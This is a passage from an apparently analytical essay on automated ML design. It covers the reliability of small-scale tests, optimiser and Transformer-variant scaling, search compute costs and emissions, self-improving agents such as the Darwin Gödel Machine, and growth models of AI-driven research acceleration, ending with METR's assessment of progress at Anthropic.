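Real designs do differ in quality. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the noise has one of $\sigma$, and both follow bell curves, the winner's real lead over the average design is

$$\text{real lead} = \text{apparent lead} \times \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}$$

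Suppose the designs' true losses have a standard deviation of $\tau = 0.004$ nats and the noise between runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.008$. The best of 100 designs then appears to beat the average design by 0.022 nats, but only a fifth of that lead is real. A search with enough compute for 400 runs could try 400 designs once each, for a real lead of about 0.005 nats. Trying 100 designs four times each would be better, because averaging four runs halves the noise and raises the real lead to 0.007 nats.

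### Retests of Transformer changes

*Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (Narang, Chung and colleagues, 2021) put 51 variants of the Transformer into one codebase and compared them with a plain version of 223 million parameters. Only 15 reached a lower loss, some by less than 0.01 nats. The clear improvements were mostly minor changes, designs that needed more parameters or time, or ideas that came from the same codebase.

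The parts found by search did not stand out. The Evolved Transformer had a higher loss than the plain Transformer (1.863 against 1.838) and tied with it on English–German translation, the task its search had used, though it needed 11% less arithmetic. Swish, an activation function that a search had popularised, did slightly worse than ReLU. Its gated form, SwiGLU, reached a loss of 1.789, but a gate with no activation function reached 1.798, so most of that gain came from the gate.

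One objection is that Narang and colleagues used the same training settings for every variant. They tested whether this mattered for one design, the Universal Transformer, by trying 25 other configurations. The best one closed about 60% of the gap to the plain Transformer, which suggests that tuning matters a lot, although the design still performed worse.

Their study shows how poorly gains transfer between codebases, but it provides little evidence about model size. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, tested 19 newer changes at 1.2 billion parameters and retrained some of them at 3 billion, again using the same recipe for every change. They judged each change by its average accuracy on 12 benchmarks. Six changes beat the baseline by more than twice the spread between its repeated runs. But 19 tests at the usual 5% threshold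 have about a 62% chance of producing at least one false positive, and only two changes passed a stricter threshold that corrects for the number of tests.

One of the two, HybridNorm, then diverged at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts. The other, Softpick, fell from first place to sixth among the seven promising changes that finished training. All seven, including the squared ReLU that the Primer search found, still beat the 3-billion-parameter baseline by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points. Results on the smaller models predicted which changes would help but not which would help most. Even the gains are uncertain, because that baseline ran only once, and an unlucky run would make all seven changes look good.

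Loss also predicted benchmark accuracy poorly for some of these designs. A version of attention that replaced the softmax had a loss only 2.4% above the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters, but its benchmark accuracy was 16 points lower.

### The best architecture at each size

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (2022), Tay, Dehghani and colleagues trained ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters. The table gives the loss for three of them. The sizes shown are for the plain Transformer, and those of the other architectures differ slightly.

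| Size | Plain Transformer | Evolved Transformer | Gated feed-forward layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 2.47 | 2.45 | 2.35 |
| 60 million | 2.02 | 2.04 | 1.97 |
| 223 million | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.71 |
| 738 million | 1.61 | 1.62 | 1.56 |
| 2.9 billion | 1.49 | 1.55 | 1.49 |

The Evolved Transformer led only at the smallest size, which fits its developers' own results, where its lead was widest at 7 million parameters. The gated version's lead disappeared at the largest size, although part of its early lead came from having 26 million parameters instead of 16 million. Developers have since used gated layers in much larger models, so this one tie is weak evidence that their advantage disappears with size.

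Tay and colleagues also fitted a line to each architecture's results and found that the plain Transformer improved fastest with compute. The Switch Transformer, a mixture-of-experts design, was among the slowest to improve, yet NVIDIA and other developers now build large mixture-of-experts models. Tay and colleagues warn that they had scaled up the largest Switch model badly, and a single poor run at the largest size can make a good design appear to scale poorly.

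### Muon and SOAP on larger models

Wen and colleagues found that the best speed-up over AdamW fell from 1.4× on smaller models to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon did no better than NAdamW, and Muon's average benchmark accuracy was 67.0%, against 67.2% for AdamW. Curves fitted to 16 runs predicted that at 7 billion parameters, with 20 training tokens per parameter, Muon would have a slightly higher loss than AdamW.

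Other studies do not show the same decline. *Factored One-sided Adam-Moment for Practical and Scalable SOAP* (2026) reports that Muon's loss was 0.057 nats lower than AdamW's at 124 million parameters and 0.041 lower at 760 million. If the lowest achievable loss on that text is about 1.9 nats, both leads are about 4% of the remaining loss, which suggests a roughly constant speed-up. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examines a change to Muon's weight decay and attributes most of its gain to a poorly tuned baseline, but finds that the small gain left after tuning the baseline grows with model size.

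NVIDIA's tests went much further. Khona and colleagues trained models with up to 72 billion parameters on 1 to 3 trillion tokens, and both Muon and SOAP reached lower losses than AdamW. The benchmark results for Muon are less consistent:

| Accuracy | 30B, AdamW | 30B, Muon | 72B, AdamW | 72B, Muon with double batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 73.4% | 73.7% | 74.6% | 74.9% |
| Harder version of MMLU | 54.5% | 58.2% | 57.5% | 59.6% |
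| Coding | 62.2% | 62.2% | 59.0% | 63.5% |
| Mathematics | 79.7% | 82.5% | 84.0% | 80.8% |
| Commonsense | 81.9% | 82.4% | 82.7% | 83.3% |

Khona and colleagues at NVIDIA did not tune Muon and AdamW separately. They scaled Muon's steps to the typical size of AdamW's and used the same learning rate for both. They report differences in loss rather than speed-ups, so their results don't show whether Muon's speed-up at this scale is closer to 1.1× or 1.4×.

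Differences in batch size and training data help reconcile the two studies. NVIDIA's standard batches held 25 million tokens, about 50 times as many as the batches Wen and colleagues chose for AdamW on a small model. Khona and colleagues found that AdamW got worse as batches grew, while Muon and SOAP still worked well with batches of up to 100 million tokens. Large batches are useful because they let more chips work at the same time. NVIDIA also trained the 30-billion-parameter model on 100 tokens per parameter. Wen and colleagues had found that the advantage of such optimisers grows with the amount of data, but their prediction for 7 billion parameters assumed much less data than NVIDIA used.

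SOAP also shows that a small test can hide a serious fault. Its standard code updates some of its internal matrices only every ten steps and leaves out the latest gradient. In a 621-million-parameter model with large batches, this made the loss oscillate before training recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged. Khona and colleagues fixed the problem by updating the matrices at every step with the current gradient included. A search based only on the smaller model's final loss could easily have missed the fault.

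### Gains that appear only at large scale

Small tests can also understate a gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that better algorithms made language-model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the source of this gain by removing well-known improvements from small models. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

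Gundlach and colleagues then compared Transformers with the older LSTMs at several sizes. The Transformer was about 8 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extending the trend to 2023 levels of compute gives a 352-fold gain. A better way of dividing compute between model size and data adds another factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the total gain the researchers can explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

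Their largest Transformer had only 29 million parameters, so the figure of 352× is itself a very long extrapolation from small models. When they varied the difference in exponents by 25%, the two changes still made up most of the gain. The 2024 estimate had treated changes in the exponent as negligible, because including them barely improved its fit to published results. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that progress may have favoured large models because developers were scaling up and looked for methods that suited that scale.

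A search on small models would probably still have ranked the Transformer above the LSTM, but it would have greatly underestimated the Transformer's advantage at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that other methods do harm at small scale and help only at large scale. A search that keeps only methods that help small models would discard them.

### Making small tests more reliable

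Testing each design at several sizes shows whether its lead grows or shrinks as models get larger. But a curve fitted to a few small models can be wrong. An influential 2020 rule called for increasing model size much faster than data, partly because it was based on models that were too small. The "Chinchilla" rule replaced it in 2022 and calls for increasing both at the same rate. Gundlach and colleagues credit this better division of compute with a 3.7× gain.

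*Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) proposes a more stable fit. It takes the exponents from AdamW's results, uses them for every optimiser, and estimates only a few scaling factors for each. This reduces the effect of noise but assumes that all optimisers improve at the same rate with size, so the method cannot show whether one optimiser's advantage fades because its exponent is smaller.

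Settings also have to change with model size. According to *On the Width Scaling of Neural Optimizers Under Matrix Operator Norms I* (2026), a learning rate tuned for a network 512 units wide can make one 2,048 units wide diverge. To choose settings for a large model, researchers can use scaling rules such as µP, which µLO also relies on, or fit a curve to the best settings at several small sizes. Wen and colleagues fitted such curves and checked them against a full search for AdamW at 1.2 billion parameters. The predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 nats of the best found in the search.

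Each optimiser needs its own curve to predict the best learning rate for larger models. In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), the best learning rate fell with the number of parameters to the power of −0.52 for AdamW and −0.42 for Muon. For a model 100 times as large, AdamW's rate should drop to about an eleventh and Muon's to about a seventh. Using AdamW's rule for Muon would set the rate more than a third too low. Even a separate curve can be wrong, because *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the usual straight-line rule predicts learning rates that are too low at larger scales. However, *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that larger models are less sensitive to their settings, so small errors do less harm.

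Changing how the small models are trained may help more. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025), the rank correlation between small and large models' results on different data recipes was below 0.75 when the small models were trained at normal learning rates. Much lower learning rates raised it above 0.92. Nobody has shown that this also works for comparing architectures.

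Zeyuan Allen-Zhu, in *Physics of Language Models*, replaces ordinary text with artificial tasks that each test one skill. When a model with 1.3 billion parameters is trained on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, changing only the random seed and data order can move its benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4%. Models of that size also fail at simple two-step reasoning, such as working out a person's birth year from the fact that they were born in the same year as someone else. They can only guess, so their scores don't show which architecture reasons better. Much smaller models learn such skills reliably on the artificial tasks.

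These tasks led Allen-Zhu to Canon layers, which mix each token's information with that of its neighbours, much as Primer's convolutions do inside attention. Canon layers doubled or quadrupled the number of reasoning steps that Transformers could manage on the artificial tasks, but their benefit was hard to see when 1.3-billion-parameter models were trained on ordinary text. A *Physics of Language Models* paper from November 2026 reports that the layers consistently improve Transformers in tests of up to 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens. The small tasks therefore predicted the larger result better than a medium-sized run on ordinary text did.

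*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that small runs alone cannot show that their results will hold on larger models. Checking this requires training larger models. A search can limit the compute needed by testing fewer designs at each larger size, as the search for Lion did.

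## What does automated design cost in computing power?

Automated design can take anywhere from a few hours on one graphics processor to 4,000 months of TPU time. The computing power needed for architecture search fell by a factor of thousands between 2016 and 2018, and the amount needed for meta-training fell even further between 2022 and 2026. Most published totals leave out much of the computing the researchers used. Whether a search is worth the computing it uses depends mainly on how much training people later do with the result.

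### The bills side by side

| System | Reported cost | In chip-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le's search, 2016 | 800 GPUs for 28 days | 537,600 GPU-hours |
| NASNet, 2017 | 500 GPUs for 4 days | 48,000 GPU-hours |
| AmoebaNet, 2018 | 450 GPUs for about 7 days | 75,600 GPU-hours |
| ENAS, 2018 | 1 GPU for 11.5 hours | 11.5 GPU-hours |
| DARTS, 2018 | 4 GPU-days | 96 GPU-hours |
| VeLO, 2022 | 4,000 TPU-months | 2.9 million TPU-hours |
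| ASI-Arch, 2025 | about 20,000 GPU-hours | 20,000 GPU-hours |
| Celo2, 2026 | 4.5 GPU-hours | 4.5 GPU-hours |
| ELO, 2026 | under 7 GPU-hours | under 7 GPU-hours |

Several papers report GPU-days as GPU-hours, which understates the computing time by a factor of 24. Zoph and colleagues give 22,400 GPU-hours for the 2016 search and 2,000 for NASNet, but each figure is their number of GPUs multiplied by the number of days, so the unit should be GPU-days. *A Survey on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) likewise lists AmoebaNet at 3,150 GPU-hours, although Real and colleagues used 450 GPUs for a week. Pham and colleagues use the right unit for NASNet but count 450 GPUs for three to four days, which gives 32,400 to 43,200 GPU-hours.

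Later papers often list DARTS at 1 GPU-day, while Liu and colleagues report 4. The lower figure presumably covers a single search, but Liu and colleagues ran four and kept the best cell.

Even with the units corrected, an hour on one chip can involve far more computation than an hour on another. The 2016 search used Nvidia's K40, and an H100 has over 200 times the peak speed (in the lower-precision arithmetic now usual for training). At peak speeds, the whole 2016 search would take about 2,300 H100-hours. ASI-Arch may therefore have used more computing power than Zoph and Le, even though it used far fewer chip-hours.

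I have left VeLO in TPU-hours for the same reason.

 

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that training VeLO, a learned optimiser, took about ten times the compute used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. That is about right if the training ran on fourth-generation TPUs at peak speed. But most of VeLO's training tasks were too small to use such a chip fully, so the training probably took much less arithmetic than the comparison suggests.

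### Why the cost fell

The computing power needed for a conventional search is roughly the number of candidates times the computing power needed to test each one. Using K40 GPUs, Zoph and Le trained 12,800 networks at an average of 42 GPU-hours each. Real and colleagues trained 20,000 on the same type of GPU at under 4 GPU-hours each, because they searched for a cell inside a small network and trained each candidate for 25 epochs instead of 50. This smaller proxy task cut the total GPU-hours by a factor of seven, even with more candidates.

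Weight sharing saved much more computation, because the search no longer had to train each candidate separately. ENAS used about 1/4,000 of NASNet's GPU-hours, on a chip of similar speed. Its network had an error rate of 2.89% on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.65% for NASNet. Pham and colleagues attribute the gap to a step they skipped, which was to train several of the final candidates and keep the best.

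Faster ways to score candidates reduced the computation further. *Searching for A Robust Neural Architecture in Four GPU Hours* (2019) describes a variant of DARTS that takes about 0.17 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search on ImageNet in Four GPU Hours* (2021) uses scores that need no training, and its CIFAR-10 search took 0.05 GPU-days, or a little over an hour. The resulting network had an error of 2.63%, about the same as NASNet's, but only a small improvement on random architectures from the DARTS space, which average about 3%. Savings at this level hardly affect the total computation, because training the final DARTS network took 1.5 GPU-days, 30 times as long as the 0.05-day search.

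Meta-training Celo2 takes little computing power, mainly because its tasks are tiny. Meta-training also updates the optimiser many times during each run, whereas VeLO's method made one update per complete run. People also designed more of Celo2 by hand. But some of the computing has moved to the user, who has to tune Celo2's learning rate and weight decay. Trying every combination of the values that Moudgil and colleagues used would take 21 training runs.

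Language models reduce the number of candidates that need testing, because their training gives them information about which designs tend to work. AgentNAS tests at most 320 networks per task, compared with 20,000 for AmoebaNet. But it trains each network separately, so it still needs more computation than weight sharing. Jeong and colleagues report that AgentNAS took 9 to 698 GPU-hours per task, while GAEA DARTS, which uses weight sharing, took 0.5 to 140 on a faster chip.

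### What the totals leave out

A published total for computing power usually covers one successful search. Real and colleagues ran five full experiments each with evolution, reinforcement learning and random search. At 3,150 GPU-days per experiment, those 15 runs come to about 47,000 GPU-days, and the researchers had also tried 13 configurations to tune the methods. Huang and colleagues tried three outer learning rates for ELO, which could triple its computing time of six and a half hours.

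Failed attempts also use computing power. In a later test with a different language model, 37% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a usable result, compared with 8% for OpenEvolve, a general-purpose evolution program. Some failures use little computing power because the system rejects the code before training, but the language model still has to write it.

GPU-hours do not include the language model's computing. ASI-Arch used OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 to propose designs, check code and analyse results, on top of its 20,000 GPU-hours. Jeong and colleagues give a rare breakdown of costs for AgentNAS. Their 17 main runs cost $988, of which $220 paid for the language model. On three of the quickest tasks, the language model cost more than the GPUs. The language model cost the most on the chess task, at $34, because it wrote long programs and had to reread them.

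The published total excludes the ablations and the nine repeat runs on each of six tasks. If each repeat run cost as much as the original, the repeats added about $2,600, well over twice the published total.

Testing designs at larger sizes can take as much computing power as finding them, or more. Xu and colleagues spent about half of ASI-Arch's GPU-hours on the 1,773 small experiments, and most of the rest presumably went on larger models. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model used to test Celo2 once would take an H100 about 55 hours at 40% of its peak speed, some twelve times as long as Celo2's meta-training.

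These figures exclude human time. People designed the search spaces, wrote the scoring programs and, for ASI-Arch, selected about 100 papers. An AgentNAS run cost $58 on average, so even a few hours of an engineer's work would cost more than the computing.

### The emissions of the Evolved Transformer

The best-known dispute over the computing used in architecture search is about its carbon emissions. In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated that the search for the Evolved Transformer had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times lower.

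Strubell and colleagues started from the 979 million training steps that the search had used. A large Transformer took 84 hours to train for 300,000 steps on a machine with eight P100 GPUs, so they calculated

$$\frac{979{,}000{,}000}{300{,}000} \times 84 \text{ hours} \approx 274{,}000 \text{ hours}$$

on such a machine. They multiplied this by its power use of about 1.5 kilowatts and added 58% for cooling and other overheads, which gave 656 megawatt-hours. At the average emissions of US electricity, that comes to 284 tonnes.

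Patterson and colleagues calculated that the search had used only 7.5 megawatt-hours. Most of the gap arose because the search tested small models as a proxy task, while the earlier estimate assumed that every step used as much energy as one for a large Transformer, which made it 18.7 times too high. The remaining factor of 4.7 arose because Google's TPUs and data centres used less energy for the same work than P100s in an average data centre. Cleaner electricity explains almost none of the difference, because both estimates work out at about 0.43 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour.

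The lower figure is the better estimate of what this search emitted. Patterson's co-authors included all three developers of the Evolved Transformer, who knew what they had run and on which machines. Strubell and colleagues had to work from a published paper that did not report energy use. An organisation with average equipment would have emitted about 15 tonnes running the same search, nearly five times the lower figure. Many people quoted the 284 tonnes as the emissions from training a single language model, but it was an estimate for a search over thousands of them.

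### When a search pays for itself

A search pays for itself in computing power when it costs less than the training it later saves:

$$C < s\,T$$

A search reduces total computing use only if $sT > C$, where $C$ is the computing power the search uses, $T$ is the amount of training people would otherwise have done with the old design, and $s$ is the fraction of that training the new design saves. If a search uses 4,000 TPU-months and the new design saves 10%, $T$ must be more than $4{,}000/0.10 = 40{,}000$ TPU-months.

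| Training speed-up | Fraction saved | Later training needed to repay 4,000 TPU-months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01× | 1% | 404,000 TPU-months |
| 1.1× | 9% | 44,000 TPU-months |
| 1.4× | 29% | 14,000 TPU-months |
| 4× | 75% | 5,300 TPU-months |

VeLO took this much computing to train, but it failed on large models, where savings would have mattered most. It did best against Adam on small tasks. If it cut the computing for each of those by 75%, and each would otherwise take an hour on one TPU, people would have to run nearly four million of them to save as much computing as its training used.

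A one-off academic search almost never saves as much computing power as it uses. DARTS took 5 GPU-days to search for and select a cell, and 1.5 to train the final network. If the new cell cut training by 10%, researchers would have to train about 33 such networks to save the 5 GPU-days the search used. Even if the cell eliminated training entirely, they would have to use it in four networks. Academic researchers usually search for higher accuracy or to test a method, so saving computing power may not be their aim. Other people's use of a published design can also help recover the computing power used in the search, because $T$ includes everyone's training.

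By this rule, a 10% saving on a single large run would be enough to recover the 4.5 GPU-hours used to train Celo2. But Celo2's steps take about 1.3 times as long as AdamW's, so it has to cut the number of steps by 23% before it saves any time.

The Evolved Transformer could have saved as much energy in training a single large model as the search for its design had used. Google used the design in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, and Patterson and colleagues put the energy for training Meena at 232 megawatt-hours. A saving of just over 3% would have been enough. It is less certain that the design saved any energy, because Tay and colleagues later found that the Evolved Transformer did worse than the plain Transformer at about that size.

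A frontier laboratory has a much larger $T$. Suppose it trains a model on 50,000 GPUs for 60 days, which is 72 million GPU-hours. A 1% saving would be 720,000 GPU-hours, enough for 36 searches the size of ASI-Arch. The laboratory can also use the improvement in later models.

But the laboratory does not know in advance that a gain found on small models will hold on a large one. If the chance is $p$, and checking the design at a larger size costs $V$, the rule becomes

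$$C + V < p\,s\,T$$

A trial run with 1% of the full run's computing would use 720,000 GPU-hours, which cancels out a 1% saving on one model. With an even chance of a 10% saving, the expected benefit is 3.6 million GPU-hours, so the same trial is well worth running. Small savings are more worth pursuing when checking them takes little computing. For example, engineers could check AlphaEvolve's faster kernel for Gemini without a trial training run.

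## Do the improvements compound?

A better training method does more than save computing if it also helps to find the next one. Researchers have tried this on a small scale with learned optimisers that meta-trained other learned optimisers, and with a coding agent that rewrote its own code. Both loops worked, but they ran for days or weeks and started from systems with a lot of room for improvement. Whether a larger loop would speed up or fade depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and on how much research the available chips can support. Published estimates support both outcomes. Progress at Anthropic is now about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI, but a rise like that could come before either a further speed-up or a fade.

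### Learned optimisers that train learned optimisers

Meta-training is itself a training run, so it needs its own optimiser, normally a human-designed one such as Adam. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* describes an attempt to replace Adam with a learned optimiser. The researchers first used Adam to meta-train an optimiser on about 6,000 small tasks, none of which involved meta-training. They then used this optimiser instead of Adam to meta-train new learned optimisers from random starting parameters.

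Over the first 10,000 updates, the new optimisers improved about as quickly under the learned optimiser as under Adam with a well-chosen learning rate. After that, the results got worse. The learned optimiser had trained networks for 10,000 steps in its own meta-training, so it probably failed for the same reason VeLO did on long runs.

The paper compares this to the first compiler that could compile itself. (A compiler translates a program into instructions for a processor.) The comparison is fair, but a compiler that can compile itself is not necessarily better than the one it replaced. The learned optimiser only matched Adam, so training the second generation with it instead of Adam brought no gain.

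Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, removed Adam altogether. They started with ten learned optimisers whose parameters were all random and ran three nested loops:

1. Each learned optimiser trains ordinary small networks.
2. Another optimiser from the same group of ten adjusts the first one's parameters so that it trains those networks better.
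3. About every three hours, a program compares two of the ten on 100 tasks. It keeps the parameters of the better one and also the optimiser that has been training it, though half the time it then picks a new trainer at random.

The experiment ran for ten days on a cluster of 500,000 processor cores, using up to 120 million core-hours. At first the optimisers diverged or learned slowly, because the optimisers training them were random too. After some days they matched a version of Adam that used the same learning rate for all tasks. Meta-training then sped up, and by the end they outperformed a version of Adam whose learning rate was tuned separately for each task.

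Metz and colleagues call this a positive feedback loop. The optimisers did train each other, but the speed-up alone doesn't prove that feedback caused it. Networks that start from random parameters often learn slowly at first and then faster, even with a fixed optimiser. A stronger test would have been to meta-train a second group of ten with Adam and compare the two curves, but the paper doesn't report one. The final comparison also used the kinds of task that the optimisers had trained on.

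Metz and colleagues do not report a plateau within the ten days. Progress would have to level off eventually, because no optimiser can push the loss on a fixed set of tasks below its minimum.

### A coding agent that rewrites itself

In the 2000s the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove this for realistic AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a test of whether the rewrite helps.

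Their system consists of coding agents. Each agent is a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, surrounded by ordinary code that sets its instructions, tools and way of working. The model stays fixed and the agent rewrites the code around it:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children.
2. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at coding tasks and proposes a new feature for itself.
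3. It writes the feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and the best agents go on to 200.
5. Every working agent joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent.

In about two weeks, a run of 80 rounds raised the share of real software faults the agents repaired on the SWE-bench test from 20% to 50%. Another run raised the score on Polyglot, which has exercises in several programming languages, from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents gained practical features that let them view part of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage of code, and make several attempts at a problem and have a language model choose the best.

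Zhang and colleagues also ran the control needed to show that improvements compound. In the control, the original agent wrote every modification, and the agents it produced never designed the next ones. These agents improved at first, but their gains soon tapered off, while the agents that modified themselves kept improving. This is the best experimental evidence so far that improving an agent can also make it better at designing the next one.

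However, the agents had many easy improvements to find, because Zhang and colleagues had deliberately kept the first one simple, with just two tools. The best evolved agent did about as well on SWE-bench as the best human-designed open-source agent, and worse than the leading private ones. Part of its higher score also came from using more computing on each task, since it made several attempts at each problem.

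The fixed model limits the agents too. When Zhang and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the best agent, its score rose to 59.5% with no further search. The original agent scored 19.0% with the same model, so the evolved code also helped a model it wasn't developed for. An agent could in principle retrain its own model, but they left this to future work because of the computing it would take. They also left open whether the agents would have kept improving in a longer run.

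Zhang and colleagues also kept the rules for choosing parents and maintaining the archive fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) cites newer systems, including Hyperagents, that can edit the procedure by which they modify themselves. An agent that codes well may still not be good at producing better coders. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), therefore evaluates an agent by its whole line of descendants. Under this measure, an agent with a mediocre score but excellent descendants would be a good choice of parent.

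### When self-improvement speeds up

A system can improve itself forever without accelerating. Economists use a simple growth model to separate the two cases. Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, for example how much a laboratory can get done on a given set of chips, and let $R$ be research effort:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,\frac{R^{\lambda}}{A^{\beta}}$$

The left side is the proportional growth rate of software quality, and $c$ is a constant. The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or duplicate work. The exponent $\beta$ sets how much harder further progress gets as software improves. With a fixed number of researchers, growth slows over time.

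Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so $R$ grows in proportion to $A$. The growth rate is then proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$, and each doubling of quality takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. With $\beta = 1$ and the first doubling as the unit of time, this gives:

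| $\lambda$ | First doubling | Second | Third | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.52 | 30 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1.3 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 4.7 |

Growth speeds up only if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$. In the first row, the software still improves itself, and ten doublings make it about a thousand times as good, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In the third row, the doublings get so short that infinitely many of them would fit into 5.3 units of time. This is impossible in practice because software would approach some physical limit first, and $\beta$ would presumably rise as it did.

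### Estimates of the exponents

Whether the improvements compound depends on the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, which researchers can estimate from history. When software has improved at a steady rate for a long time, $R^\lambda$ and $A^\beta$ must have grown at the same rate. The ratio is therefore the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If effort doubled every 24 months and quality doubled every 18, the ratio would be $24/18 \approx 1.3$.

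In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a central value of 1.2 for AI software. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 includes both a strong slowdown and a very rapid explosion.

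Better statistics won't easily narrow the uncertainty about the ratio, because nobody has a good record of research effort and the simple model ignores the fact that researchers had more computing power every year. If most past gains in efficiency appear only at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues found, then laboratories needed growing computing power to benefit from them. The ratio would therefore be lower for AI researchers working with a fixed stock of chips.

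### The dispute over chips for experiments

Researchers have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. A million AI researchers who share one small cluster might spend most of their time waiting for results. To allow for this, economists split research effort into labour $L$ and computing power for experiments $K$:

$$R = \left(\tfrac12 K^{\rho} + \tfrac12 L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

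The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. In the table, both inputs start at 1, and labour then increases while computing power stays fixed.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 1,000 times the labour | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | none |
| 2 | 4.3 | 266 | none |

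If the value is below 1, adding researchers eventually stops helping. A value of exactly 1 still makes an explosion much harder, because effort then grows only with the square root of labour, and growth speeds up only if $\lambda/2$ is greater than $\beta$. The example with $\lambda = 1.3$ would no longer meet this condition.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated $\sigma$ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted a laboratory's research computing directly, $\sigma$ was well above 1, which would mean that labour could replace chips. When they instead assumed that useful experiments have to be about as large as the leading models, and measured computing by how many such experiments it could run, $\sigma$ was close to zero, which would mean that labour could not replace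 chips. Data from four companies are very limited, and the estimate depends on the model's assumptions.

The dispute is therefore partly about whether small experiments are good enough, which is also the main difficulty for automated design. Small tests did not show how serious the fault in SOAP's code was, but Allen-Zhu's artificial tasks correctly predicted a gain on much larger models.

Erdil doubts that better software alone could set off an explosion. In essays from 2025, Erdil argues that ideas and experiments are complements, and that past algorithmic progress came while computing power was growing very fast, so it is weak evidence of what researchers could achieve without that growth.

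Davidson replies that more capable researchers would get more out of their experiments, because they could choose better ones, stop hopeless runs early and learn more from small models. More efficient algorithms would also let the same chips run more experiments. In the formula, $K$ would then grow along with $L$, and the original condition of $\lambda > \beta$ would apply again. This reply is strongest if experiments can stay the same size. If experiments have to grow with the leading models, the extra efficiency goes into larger runs instead of more runs.

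Current AI does only part of the work, which weakens the loop further. *My picture of the present in AI*, an essay written before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, estimates that AI made engineering at a leading laboratory 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall gain is smaller because engineering is only some of the labour, labour is only one input to better algorithms, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60–80% of progress. If that share is 70%, overall progress that is 1.175 times as fast means that algorithms improved about 1.25 times as fast.

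### Anthropic's pace of progress

METR examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, including results for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 of its staff. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judges overall that models are improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

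METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, a pace of 2 would have been about 1.2 without AI. Staff told METR that AI helps mainly as an assistant to people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across reasonable ways of analysing the data, and is 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR says the all-developer estimate may be lower because the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

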